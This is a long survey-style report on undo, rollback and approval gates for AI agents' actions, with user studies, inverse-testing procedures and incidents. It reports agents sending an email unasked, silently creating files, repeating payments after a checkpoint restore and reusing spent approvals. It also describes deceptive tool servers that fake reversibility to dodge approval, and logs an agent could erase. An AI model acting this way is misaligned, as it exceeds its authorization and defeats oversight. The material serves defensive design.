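A company can still limit the damage from an irreversible action by previewing its effects, holding changes in a private copy, capping the total, or delaying the action.

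| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Shows a person the likely effects | The preview may be wrong, or nobody may read it carefully |
| Staged changes | Collects changes privately until someone releases them | It can't include what outside services do |
| Spending cap | Limits the total loss | Some harms, such as disclosing a secret, have no clear price |
| Delay | Leaves time to stop the action | Someone has to check, and urgent actions can't wait |

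An approval request should describe an action's effects rather than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval request had told the user too little. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. "Email 4,312 customers, including 260 who unsubscribed" lets the reviewer see the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action.

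Some effects are hard to predict from the command alone. The cyberattack response system in *SENTINEL-RL* first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network, which can reveal that isolating a machine would cut off the only working DNS server. Few companies have such a copy, and an outdated one could make a harmful action look safe.

The reviewer may also want to change the action rather than accept or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents allow this by returning the call so that a person can edit its arguments.

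Staging can replace many approvals with one. If the agent prepares 100 price changes in a private copy of the catalogue, a person can review and publish them all at once. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a system that holds reversible changes in a similar buffer and sends irreversible calls through a separate process.

A system can also delay irreversible calls until the agent has settled the facts they depend on. *MemTX* (2026) blocks a refund until the agent has committed its conclusion that the customer qualifies. This helps when two agents are working on the same case and one has found conflicting information.

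Spending caps need to cover the total as well as each action. Suppose the shop lets its agent send gift cards of up to $50 without asking. The agent could send 40 in an afternoon and spend $2,000 without breaking the rule. A daily cap of $200 would stop it after four. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) found the same problem across groups of agents. Gates that judged each action separately approved all of them, and the total exposure reached up to 48 times the limit. When the software deducted each action's exposure from a shared budget before the action ran, the total stayed within the limit, as long as the amounts deducted were correct.

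Delaying an irreversible action provides some of the benefits of undo. In the earlier calculation, if someone checks the queue and catches 90% of mistakes before they go out, the expected cost falls from $10 to $1 (0.02 × 0.1 × $500), plus the cost of checking.

A preview and a delay suit mass emails, and a cap suits payments. *Parallax* (2026) recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions that reach external systems. The gate should refuse any call where a single mistake would be intolerable, such as sending the whole customer database to an outsider, even if someone is available to approve it.

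## How missing undo affects what people will delegate

An approval rule matters only once somebody has given the agent a task. The shop's manager may let the agent look up orders but never let it email customers, even if the approval rule would allow it. One common explanation is that people withhold tasks from an agent, or insist on approving each step, when they can't undo its mistakes. If so, people should give a company's agents more work after it adds undo to its tools. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this claim, but none of them varied undo by itself.

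### Trust, delegation and control

The claim is about *willingness to delegate*, or whether someone hands over a task and on what terms. This differs from *trust in competence*, the belief that the agent will do the task correctly, and from *felt control*, the belief that one could stop or correct the agent.

People's willingness to delegate a task may depend on whether they can undo mistakes as well as on how reliable they think the agent is. A manager who thinks an agent gets 99% of emails right may still write to an angry customer personally, yet let a much less reliable agent tidy a spreadsheet because restoring the old version takes one click. Undo doesn't make the agent more accurate, so if people do decide this way, adding it should increase delegation even when their trust in the agent's competence stays the same. To test this, a study would have to measure delegation as well as trust.

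People also decline to delegate tasks for reasons unrelated to undo. In Yan's study, for example, many people refused to let an assistant read private messages, although reading leaves nothing to undo.

### An email and a file check

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) seems to support the claim most directly. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's own computer. None of the students had used it before. The files were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

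| Task | Researchers' label | Success | Trust | Wanting approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

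Students wanted to approve the email far more than any other task, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The file check had higher stakes, since a mistake could mean submitting the wrong version of a graded assignment, but students were content to let the agent do it without asking. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to outsiders, rather than high stakes alone, lowers trust.

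Their own labels make it hard to explain the approval scores by irreversibility alone. They classed both the email and the file check as irreversible, yet the file check had the lowest approval score. The file check also looks mislabeled, because the agent only identified a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything.

If the file check counts as reversible, the email is the only irreversible task, but it was also the only one that reached another person. Students also rated it the least successful, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected the ratings too. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes.

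The students' comments suggest a different explanation. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without authorization.

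Students also regretted delegating when the agent's action was easy to undo. When the agent planned the schedule, it saved a copy as a file without telling them, and eight students were surprised to find it. They could simply delete the file, so irreversibility doesn't explain their discomfort. One student complained specifically that the agent hadn't mentioned the file.

When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 students chose better previews, 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts and 13 chose better security guarantees. Undo was not among the top requests. It may not have occurred to them because nobody can recall a delivered email. A short delay before sending would have given them another chance to check the text, but the study didn't include one.

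The study also didn't measure delegation, because the students had to use the agent for every task. Afterwards, nine said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many daily tasks. The ratings are good evidence that people want to see a message before an agent sends it in their name, but weak evidence that undo would lead people to delegate more.

### Rollback as part of a larger interface

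The *Task-State Governance* paper also reports a user study in which 37 people supervised an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window beside a video of the agent's screen. About half started with each interface. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so the agent took the same steps and made the same errors with both interfaces.

Each participant did three short tasks per interface, such as bookmarking a post or changing a reply to a calendar invitation. Partway through, the situation changed, for example when the experimenter announced a new target or asked the participant to undo what the agent had just done. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

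| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Recovery control, average of four questions | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| "I knew how to stop or redirect the system" | 5.68 | 4.43 |
| "I was able to correct it" | 5.49 | 4.59 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Number of rollbacks | 17 | 4 |

*Task-State Governance* reports that 13 of the 17 rollbacks with TaskVM happened in tasks where the script did not call for one. This is better evidence of demand for undo than a questionnaire answer, because people chose to use it.

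But TaskVM differs from the chat window in much more than rollback. It shows the values the user wants next to the application's current values, lets the user mark data that the agent must leave alone, and displays reports from a separate checking program. Any of these could make people trust it more. Only one of the four "recovery control" questions asks about correcting the agent's past actions, and the largest gain was in knowing how to stop or redirect the agent. To measure what rollback adds, the researchers would have needed a version of TaskVM without rollback.

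Participants also felt more in control, but their interventions were no more successful. In the tasks that tested this, the participant's intervention had produced the required result by the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the two interfaces would perform equally well outside the replay setup, but it is a reason to measure felt control and actual control separately.

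Fourteen people from the main study later returned to try TaskVM with a live model on tasks they chose themselves. One asked for automatic checkpoints at every step "so I can roll back at any time". Another wanted the system to identify the points where problems were likely. These requests suggest some people value undo once they have used it. But the fourteen had found TaskVM much less demanding than the chat window in the main study, while participants who didn't return had found almost no difference, so their views probably aren't typical.

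### What people do when they can choose

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded which tasks people actually handed to an AI assistant. They built a website for managing posts and user accounts, with an assistant that could do everything users could do through the ordinary pages. Seventy-three undergraduates did 16 tasks, including three deletions. One group had no assistant, another could use the assistant freely, and a third was told to rely on it as much as possible.

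Dizon and colleagues found no significant relationship between the type of operation and use of the assistant, even though they describe deletion as destructive and hard to undo. If people avoid delegating what they can't undo, participants should have done the deletions themselves. About half the variation in assistant use came from differences between participants, some of whom delegated a lot and others very little, whatever the task.

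This is weak evidence against the claim. The participants were deleting records on a website built for the experiment, so they had little to lose from a mistake. After each successful change, the site also took them to the affected page, where they could see the result. And the experiment compared different operations rather than the same deletion with and without an undo.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers real work, where mistakes have consequences. Only 0.8% of the calls in its sample were irreversible. This could be because people keep irreversible tasks away from agents, or because programming, the most common use, seldom involves irreversible steps.

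Anthropic also estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. It considers this an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The two percentages are separate totals, so they don't show whether people watched the irreversible calls more closely.

People are increasingly willing to let Anthropic's coding agent run without approvals, and there are several possible explanations. Programmers can often return to an earlier version of their code, which fits the claim about undo. They can also test code before releasing it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. The agent has also become more competent, which alone could account for much of the change. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3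 per session.

### Wanting to be able to change one's mind

Older research on ordinary choices gives clearer evidence that people like being able to change their minds. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) described to 89 students an experiment in which participants would choose an art poster to take home. In one version the choice was final, and in the other participants could swap the poster within a month. Most of the students (66.3%) preferred the version that allowed a swap.

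People who prefer a choice they can revise might be happier with a final one. In an experiment by Gilbert and Ebert, students whose choice of poster was final liked it more 15 minutes later, while those who could still swap did not. Students asked to predict their feelings expected no such difference. The proposed explanation is that people make peace with what they can't change, but keep looking for faults while they can still change it. *Reversible decisions* (2013) also states that people say they prefer revisable choices, and reports three further studies of why such choices leave them less satisfied.

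These findings support the idea that people would choose a tool with undo over one without it. They don't show that people would delegate more, because the students chose their own posters without an agent.

The lower satisfaction is not an argument against undo either. A student can learn to love a poster, but a parcel sent to the wrong house stays there however the shop's staff feel about it. Staff should look for faults during an undo window. A company that tests undo by asking whether people are satisfied with the agent's work could therefore reject a useful feature, so counting the mistakes they catch would be a better test.

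### When undo makes people careless

If undo leads people to delegate more, it may also lead them to check less. Someone who believes every change is recoverable might skim the agent's summary, give vaguer instructions or hand over harder tasks.

The cost calculation from the discussion of approvals shows how much this could matter. In that example, a mistake costs $500 if it stands and $5 if someone undoes it, and reviewing an action costs $2. Suppose staff at first catch 90% of mistakes in time but become less careful once they get used to undo.

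| Situation | Actions that are mistakes | Caught in time | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, with careful staff | 2% | 90% | $1.09 |
| Undo, with staff who check less | 2% | 70% | $3.07 |
| Undo, with less checking and harder tasks | 4% | 70% | $6.14 |
| No undo, and nobody asks | 2% | None | $10.00 |

Even careless use of undo costs the shop less here than acting without undo. But careless use costs more than the $2 for asking first, so the shop could lose money by dropping approvals.

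A false promise of undo is worse than having no undo. Staff who know that an action can't be undone ask first, which costs $2. If they wrongly believe it can be undone, they let the agent act and expect that to cost about $1. The actual cost is $10, or $20 if they have also started giving the agent tasks on which it makes twice as many mistakes.

People may wrongly believe that an action can be undone even if no one has lied to them. Before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer who had restored a volume through the dashboard could easily have assumed that API deletions could be undone the same way. An undo can also be too awkward to use. Gilbert and Ebert point out that some shops attract customers with a returns policy, then require original tags or shipment out of state, so that few people return anything.

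Direct evidence of carelessness is scarce. In the TaskVM study, some participants answered questions about what the agent had changed and rated their confidence. Average confidence was about 70% with both TaskVM and the chat window, but only 12 of 21 sets of answers were entirely correct with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat window. People were overconfident with both, but slightly less so with TaskVM, which had the better rollback. The samples are too small to be conclusive, and TaskVM's display of current values may have helped more than its rollback did.

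Anthropic's experienced users also interrupt the agent more often as they approve fewer actions in advance, which suggests they are still paying attention. But an interruption shows only that someone was watching. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Counting undetected mistakes would be a more direct test, but it would be much harder to do.

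### How to show undo honestly

A person deciding whether to let an agent act needs to know what an undo would restore, what it would leave changed, and how long it will be available. The tool contract already contains this information. The interface has to show it where people will read it, without overstating what the undo can do.

The word "undo" on a button is often too vague, because it suggests that everything will return to how it was. It is safer to name the action that the button will carry out:

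| Agent's action | Vague label | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an address | Undo change | "Restore 12 Oak Street. Parcels already sent will not be redirected." |
| Charged a card $100 | Undo payment | "Refund $100. The shop loses a $3.20 fee, and the customer may wait 10 business days." |
| Queued an email | Undo send | "Stop this email. You can do this until 2:10 p.m." |
| Sent an email | Undo send | "Send a correction. Recipients will still have the first email." |
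| Moved a customer to the trash | Undo delete | "Restore this customer by December 31, 10:00 UTC. One cancelled email will stay cancelled." |
| Erased a customer | Undo delete (disabled) | "Nobody can restore this customer." |

The two email rows describe the same email a few minutes apart, so the software has to update the wording as events happen. When the email leaves the queue, the button that stops it should disappear, because users would otherwise think they could still stop the email. If a colleague changes the address after the agent does, the interface should show the newer address and ask the user what to do instead of offering to restore the old one.

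The approval request for an irreversible or costly action should include whether the action can be undone, next to a preview of what the agent will send or change. Most of the OpenClaw students wanted a preview, and undo does not replace one when the action will reach another person.

The interface should report every change an action makes, even if the change is easy to reverse. The students who found an unexpected file could have deleted it at once, but they had to discover it first. Minor changes can go in a list that people can read later, so that they don't start ignoring the notices.

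Before running an undo that covers several steps, the interface should list what will happen to each one, as TaskVM's rollback screen does. To test the limits of undo, one task in the user study had the experimenter ask for an undo after the agent had sent a chat message, and the interface had to report that it couldn't take the message back.

After an attempted undo, the interface should report only what the software has confirmed, such as "Stripe has accepted the refund" rather than "Payment undone". If it's uncertain whether an undo will work, the interface should show that too.

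### An experiment that would isolate undo

Pochampally and colleagues call for a study that varies reversibility and visibility to others independently while keeping the stakes the same. The study could have people manage appointments with an agent's help. For each appointment that needs moving, they could move it themselves, let the agent move it, or let the agent move it with their approval.

The calendar would be either private or shared with a colleague, who sees each change immediately. Changes would either stay reversible for ten minutes or lock at once, giving four conditions. The same locking rule should apply to changes people make by hand, so that the agent isn't at an artificial disadvantage.

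Restoring an appointment in the shared calendar wouldn't erase the colleague's memory of the wrong time. But the colleague sees the wrong time whether or not the change is locked, so comparing the two shared-calendar conditions shows the effect of being able to correct the entry.

The conditions have to be the same in every other way. Everyone would use the same agent and learn beforehand that it gets nine appointments in ten right. Participants would start with a $10 bonus and lose $1 for each appointment still wrong at the end. The agent would show no previews, and the order of the conditions would be random.

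The possible explanations predict different patterns of delegation:

| What delegation depends on | Private, with undo | Private, no undo | Shared, with undo | Shared, no undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | High | Low | High | Low |
| Visibility to others | High | High | Low | Low |
| Irreversibility and visibility combined | High | High | High | Low |

The third pattern would support what Pochampally and colleagues concluded from the email task. If people delegated about equally in all four conditions, that would agree with what Dizon and colleagues found for deletions.

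The researchers should record each choice and ask participants separately how much they trust the agent's competence and how much control they feel they have. They should also log whether people open an appointment to check it, and count the mistakes left at the end. If people delegate more with undo and also leave more mistakes uncorrected, undo has made them careless. Repeating the experiment with previews would show whether undo still matters once people can see a change before it happens.

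If each person makes one choice, a study would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in delegation from 60% without undo to 75% with it. Detecting a 15-point difference between undo's effect for shared calendars and its effect for private ones would take about four times as many people. Having each person make choices in all four conditions should considerably reduce the number of people needed, because people differ so much in how readily they delegate.

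A small addition to the study would also test the wording of the undo option. Half the participants with undo could see a button marked only "Undo", and the other half a message such as "Restore the old time until 3:15 p.m. Your colleague has already seen the new time." The researchers could then ask both groups what the button would and wouldn't reverse, and compare how often each group delegates changes it wrongly believes it can take back.

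## Testing inverses, and how undo fails or is abused

Nobody can honestly label an undo button without checking what the undo does. This matters in practice because companies often use undo. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone, because the command may not work in the conditions where someone needs it.

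### A test procedure

The basic test has four steps:

1. Record the declared observables, and as much of the surrounding state as is practical.
2. Run the action and record the state again.
3. Run the inverse.
4. Record the state a third time and compare it with the first record.

The second record shows whether the action changed the state. If the action silently failed, the first and last records will match even if the inverse does nothing. The tester should also read the state directly from the database or service, because the tool's own report may be wrong.

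An exact inverse passes if every declared observable has its original value. A compensating inverse passes if every difference is listed as residue in the contract and is no larger than the contract allows. For example, a refund that costs the shop $3.20 passes if the contract lists that fee. If a foreign card makes the fee $5.70, the refund fails unless the contract covers that case.

Differences outside the declared observables don't fail the test, but the designer should look at each one and decide whether anyone relies on it. A designer who does this would notice the empty table that SQLite leaves behind.

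Both kinds of inverse must also preserve other people's later changes, or refuse and give the reason. The tester should count refusals separately from restorations, because otherwise an inverse that always refused could pass several of the tests below.

### Testing the address tool

Suppose `update_customer_address` now saves the old address, and its contract promises an exact inverse on the address column for 7 days. Customer 1042 lives at 12 Oak Street, and the record is at version 7. The agent changes the address to 9 Elm Road, which makes it version 8. The undo tool checks the deadline and the caller's permission, then runs this command:

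```sql
UPDATE customers
SET address = '12 Oak Street', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 8;
```

Each test starts from a fresh copy of the record.

| Test | What the tester does after the agent's change | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Runs the undo | The address is 12 Oak Street |
| Later change elsewhere | Edits customer 1043, then runs the undo | 12 Oak Street is back, and the edit to 1043 survives |
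| Later change to the same address | Changes it to 5 Pine Lane, then runs the undo | The undo refuses, and 5 Pine Lane stays |
| End of the window | Runs the undo a minute before the deadline, and in a second trial a minute after | The early undo works, and the late one refuses and says that the window has closed |
| Reduced permissions | Removes the agent's permission to edit customers, then runs the undo | The undo refuses, and works for an account that has the permission |
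| Crash | Restarts the server, then runs the undo | The address is 12 Oak Street |
| Repeated undo | Runs the undo twice in a row, and in a second trial twice at once | One call restores the address, and the other changes nothing and reports that the undo has already run |

A tool that keeps the old addresses only in the server's memory can pass every other test and fail the crash test.

A crash can also happen partway through a call. Sah and colleagues define five points at which a fault can occur: before the change, during it, after it but before the reply arrives, after the reply but before the agent saves its progress, and during compensation. Their experiments cover only the first three, so they don't show what happens when the undo fails halfway.

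Their benchmark checks the history of effects as well as the final state, which is a good practice to copy. If the address tool emails the customer after every change, a series of retries could end with the right address and four confusing emails. Checking only the customer's record would miss the emails.

The tester should also repeat the undo after the customer has really moved to 9 Elm Road. The version check should block the second call, because the record has reached version 10.

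To test the deadline without waiting a week, the tester can shorten the window or move the clock forward in a test system. This may not test the job that deletes old copies in the live system, so the shop should also change a dummy customer's address there and undo the change on the sixth day.

The permission test matters because a company may well revoke an agent's access as soon as the agent makes a serious mistake. If only the agent can run the undo, revoking its access also disables the undo. The contract should name another account that can run it.

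Repeating an identical test adds little when the undo is ordinary code and nothing else varies. It is more useful when an LLM chooses the calls or an outside service sometimes fails. Even then, 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, since an undo that fails that often would still pass all 20 tests about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

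Test results also go out of date. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) examined how agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, resume after an interruption. Two faults reported in the 1.1 releases of the LangGraph framework were gone in version 1.2.9. A designer should therefore rerun the tests whenever the tool or a service it uses changes.

Few published studies test undo this thoroughly. Waghmare and Sufi tested it with and without later changes, but not with crashes, expired undo windows, changed permissions or simultaneous writes. Ding and colleagues found no shared benchmark for comparing rollback systems.

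### Reopening a tab in three browsers

Waghmare and Sufi also tested closing a browser tab, which most people think of as easy to undo. An agent can close a tab containing a half-written form, and browsers have a command to reopen the last closed tab. The researchers typed drafts into a test page, closed the tab, reopened it and compared the text.

They built five versions of the page. Three saved the draft in the browser, using either *session storage*, which is meant to last only as long as the tab, or *local storage*, which is meant to last longer. The table shows what came back when they reopened the tab.

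| How the page kept the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, session storage | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, local storage after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, local storage after the first edit only | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
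| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Whether a draft survived also depended on how the page was reopened. When the researchers opened the page's address in a new tab instead of reopening the old one, unsaved drafts were lost in all three browsers. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same *profile*, the folder where a browser keeps a user's data, also lost unsaved drafts but restored drafts that had been saved after every change. With a separate profile, those were lost too. An agent that starts each session with a clean profile could therefore lose a draft that a person using the same browser would keep.

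Each result comes from two drafts, each tested twice. The researchers controlled Safari through its ordinary menus and the other browsers through automation software, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. They also didn't test pages that save drafts on a server, as many email services do.

The registry classifies closing a tab as R3 (hard to recover), and Sufi's own review classified closing the browser as R4 (irreversible). Both labels overstate how hard it is to recover text from a plain text box in Firefox, and R3 may understate it for an unsaved rich-text draft. Whether an action can be undone depends on the setting as well as the tool, so a label attached only to the tool's name will be wrong in some settings. The contract for a tab-closing tool should state the browser, the kind of page and how to undo the close.

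A designer could also have the tool save the form's text outside the browser before closing the tab, so that recovery no longer depends on what the browser keeps. The tester would still have to check that the tool can put the text back into each kind of editor.

### Undo that only seems to work

The page that saved only the first edit is an example of *false undo*, in which a recovery mechanism exists and may even run without an error, but doesn't recover what the user needs. These are some common forms:

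| What the designer relies on | Why it fails | How to find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A backup stored with the data | Deleting the data deletes the backup, as PocketOS found in its Railway dashboard | Delete a test object completely, then restore it |
| A saved copy | The copy is incomplete or out of date | Compare all the observables, including large files and links |
| A trash folder or version history | It has already discarded the version that the user needs | Run the undo just before and just after the limit |
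| A restore command | The agent can see the command but lacks permission to run it | Run it from the agent's own account |
| A nightly backup | The backup job has been failing, or nobody can read the files | Restore something from it regularly |

Limits on saved copies can be easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues describe Hermes, a general-purpose agent that can save a project's files before changing them. By default, it leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. If the agent damages a 12-megabyte spreadsheet, the rollback command can run normally but leave the spreadsheet damaged.

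The limit of 20 checkpoints also restricts how far back a user can undo, measured in changes rather than days. Hermes saves each folder at most once per *turn*, the work it does in response to one message. If an agent edits the same folder in every turn, the oldest checkpoint would be lost on the 21st turn, which might be an hour into a busy session. If it edits a file five times in one turn, the user can return to the version before the first edit but not to the versions in between.

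### The lost television season

In October 2026, news sites reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere. The claim came from unnamed sources cited by the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, who said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but the article also included the broadcaster's denial.

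The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account over a day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. It first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup. That afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff. The latest account, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), also reports human error at Mastiff and says no AI was involved.

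TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment, so outsiders can't check the finding. Still, the case shouldn't be counted as an example of an agent deleting data, because the only evidence for that is anonymous and the one investigation contradicts it.

The accounts agree that the edited season is gone, that the backup failed and that the raw footage survives. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work. TV4 has moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027 while editors recut the season. Whoever or whatever deleted the files, a working backup would have saved most of that work. Restoring one episode as a test might have revealed the backup problem while the edit still existed.

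### When a server's promise of undo is false

MCP's warning about untrusted hints should apply to undo contracts too. If a server wrongly describes a permanent deletion as reversible, through carelessness, dishonesty or an outdated description, an approval gate that relies on that description will let the deletion run without approval.

A company can protect itself by keeping its own list of tools whose inverses it has tested and treating every other tool that changes something as irreversible. The list should record the version of each tool's definition. If the definition changes, the tool comes off the list until someone retests its inverse.

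Testing catches carelessly built servers better than those built to deceive, because a deceptive server could restore data during the test and not afterwards. It can also change its behaviour without changing its definition. For data the company must not lose, it should keep a copy that the server can't reach, or continue to require approval.

### Who may run an undo

An undo tool changes data, and one that can undo anything needs permission to write almost everything. This makes it more powerful than most of the tools whose actions it reverses. Undoing the removal of a former employee's access restores that access, and undoing a software update can bring back a security flaw.

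Security researchers call one form of this risk the *confused deputy* problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that a program with broad authority can be led to misuse it on behalf of someone with less. Suppose a support worker at the shop, who can't edit salaries, asks an agent to undo last week's payroll change. If the undo tool checks only that the saved copy exists, it will use its own permissions to restore the old salaries.

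Tallam proposes limiting an agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation has. If a worker can read orders and edit addresses, and the agent can edit addresses and restore customers, the only thing the agent can do for that worker is edit addresses. The program that calculates these limits got them right in every test, but Tallam hasn't yet tested the full system with working agents.

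The server should authorize each undo separately, because the caller may have lost permissions since the original change. It is reasonable to let an agent undo its own recent changes with the permission it needed to make them, and to require a person for anything older or made by someone else. If every undo required an administrator, small mistakes might stand until the undo window closed.

Each undo should apply to only one action. A tool called `undo_last_change` is risky because another change may arrive between the agent's decision and its call, and the tool would then undo that change instead. A handle avoids this if the server ties it to one action on one record. The server should mark the handle as used in the same transaction that restores the record, so that a crash can't leave one done without the other.

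### When a restored agent acts again

Rolling back an agent's memory creates a different danger, because the agent forgets actions whose effects remain. It may then repeat a payment in a form that the bank doesn't recognize as a duplicate (see the discussion of snapshots).

*ACRFence* reports a test of restoring checkpoints, using a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that didn't.

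A restored agent may also be left with a one-time approval that it has already used. In the same experiments, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both trials. A service that kept its own record of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

*ACRFence* proposes a log between the agent and its tools that records each irreversible effect. After a restore, a second LLM compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as one that has already run, the agent gets the earlier result and the call is not run again. If it differs in substance, such as by naming another recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.

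This design is promising but untested, since the researchers hadn't built it when they published the paper. They acknowledge that the second LLM could misclassify a call. If it mistook an intended second payment of $500 for a repeat of the first, the recipient wouldn't receive the second payment, but the agent would report success.

Khan found related faults in released software. After a crash, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as done. Another framework, CrewAI, repeated completed steps when restoring a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation.

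LangGraph allowed only one action per approval when attempts to use the approval came one after another. But when several processes resumed from the same approval at once, every process ran the action in 36 of 40 test settings. The repeated-undo test for the address tool therefore includes two simultaneous calls.

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared store before it does anything else. In ten repetitions with each of two storage systems, only one process proceeded each time. The same method would work for undo handles.

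After a rollback, an agent may also rely on checks that no longer apply. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If a rollback brings back the old files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the malware as verified software. Storing a fingerprint of the scanned files with the result would let the software detect the mismatch. Without a fingerprint, the software should discard earlier results after any rollback and repeat the checks.

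### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

These protections depend on a record of the agent's outside actions that neither a restore nor the agent can erase. If the record is in a database that the agent can edit, a mistaken clean-up can delete both the data and the only list of what to repair.

The software that runs the tool calls should therefore write the log to a separate system, where the agent's account can add entries only through that software and can't change or delete them. The software should write one entry before each call and another when the result arrives. If a call has no result entry, it may or may not have taken effect, and someone has to check with the outside service before retrying or undoing it.

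Tallam also recommends making such records tamper-evident, so that an investigator can tell if anyone has altered them. A common method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system with a different administrator.
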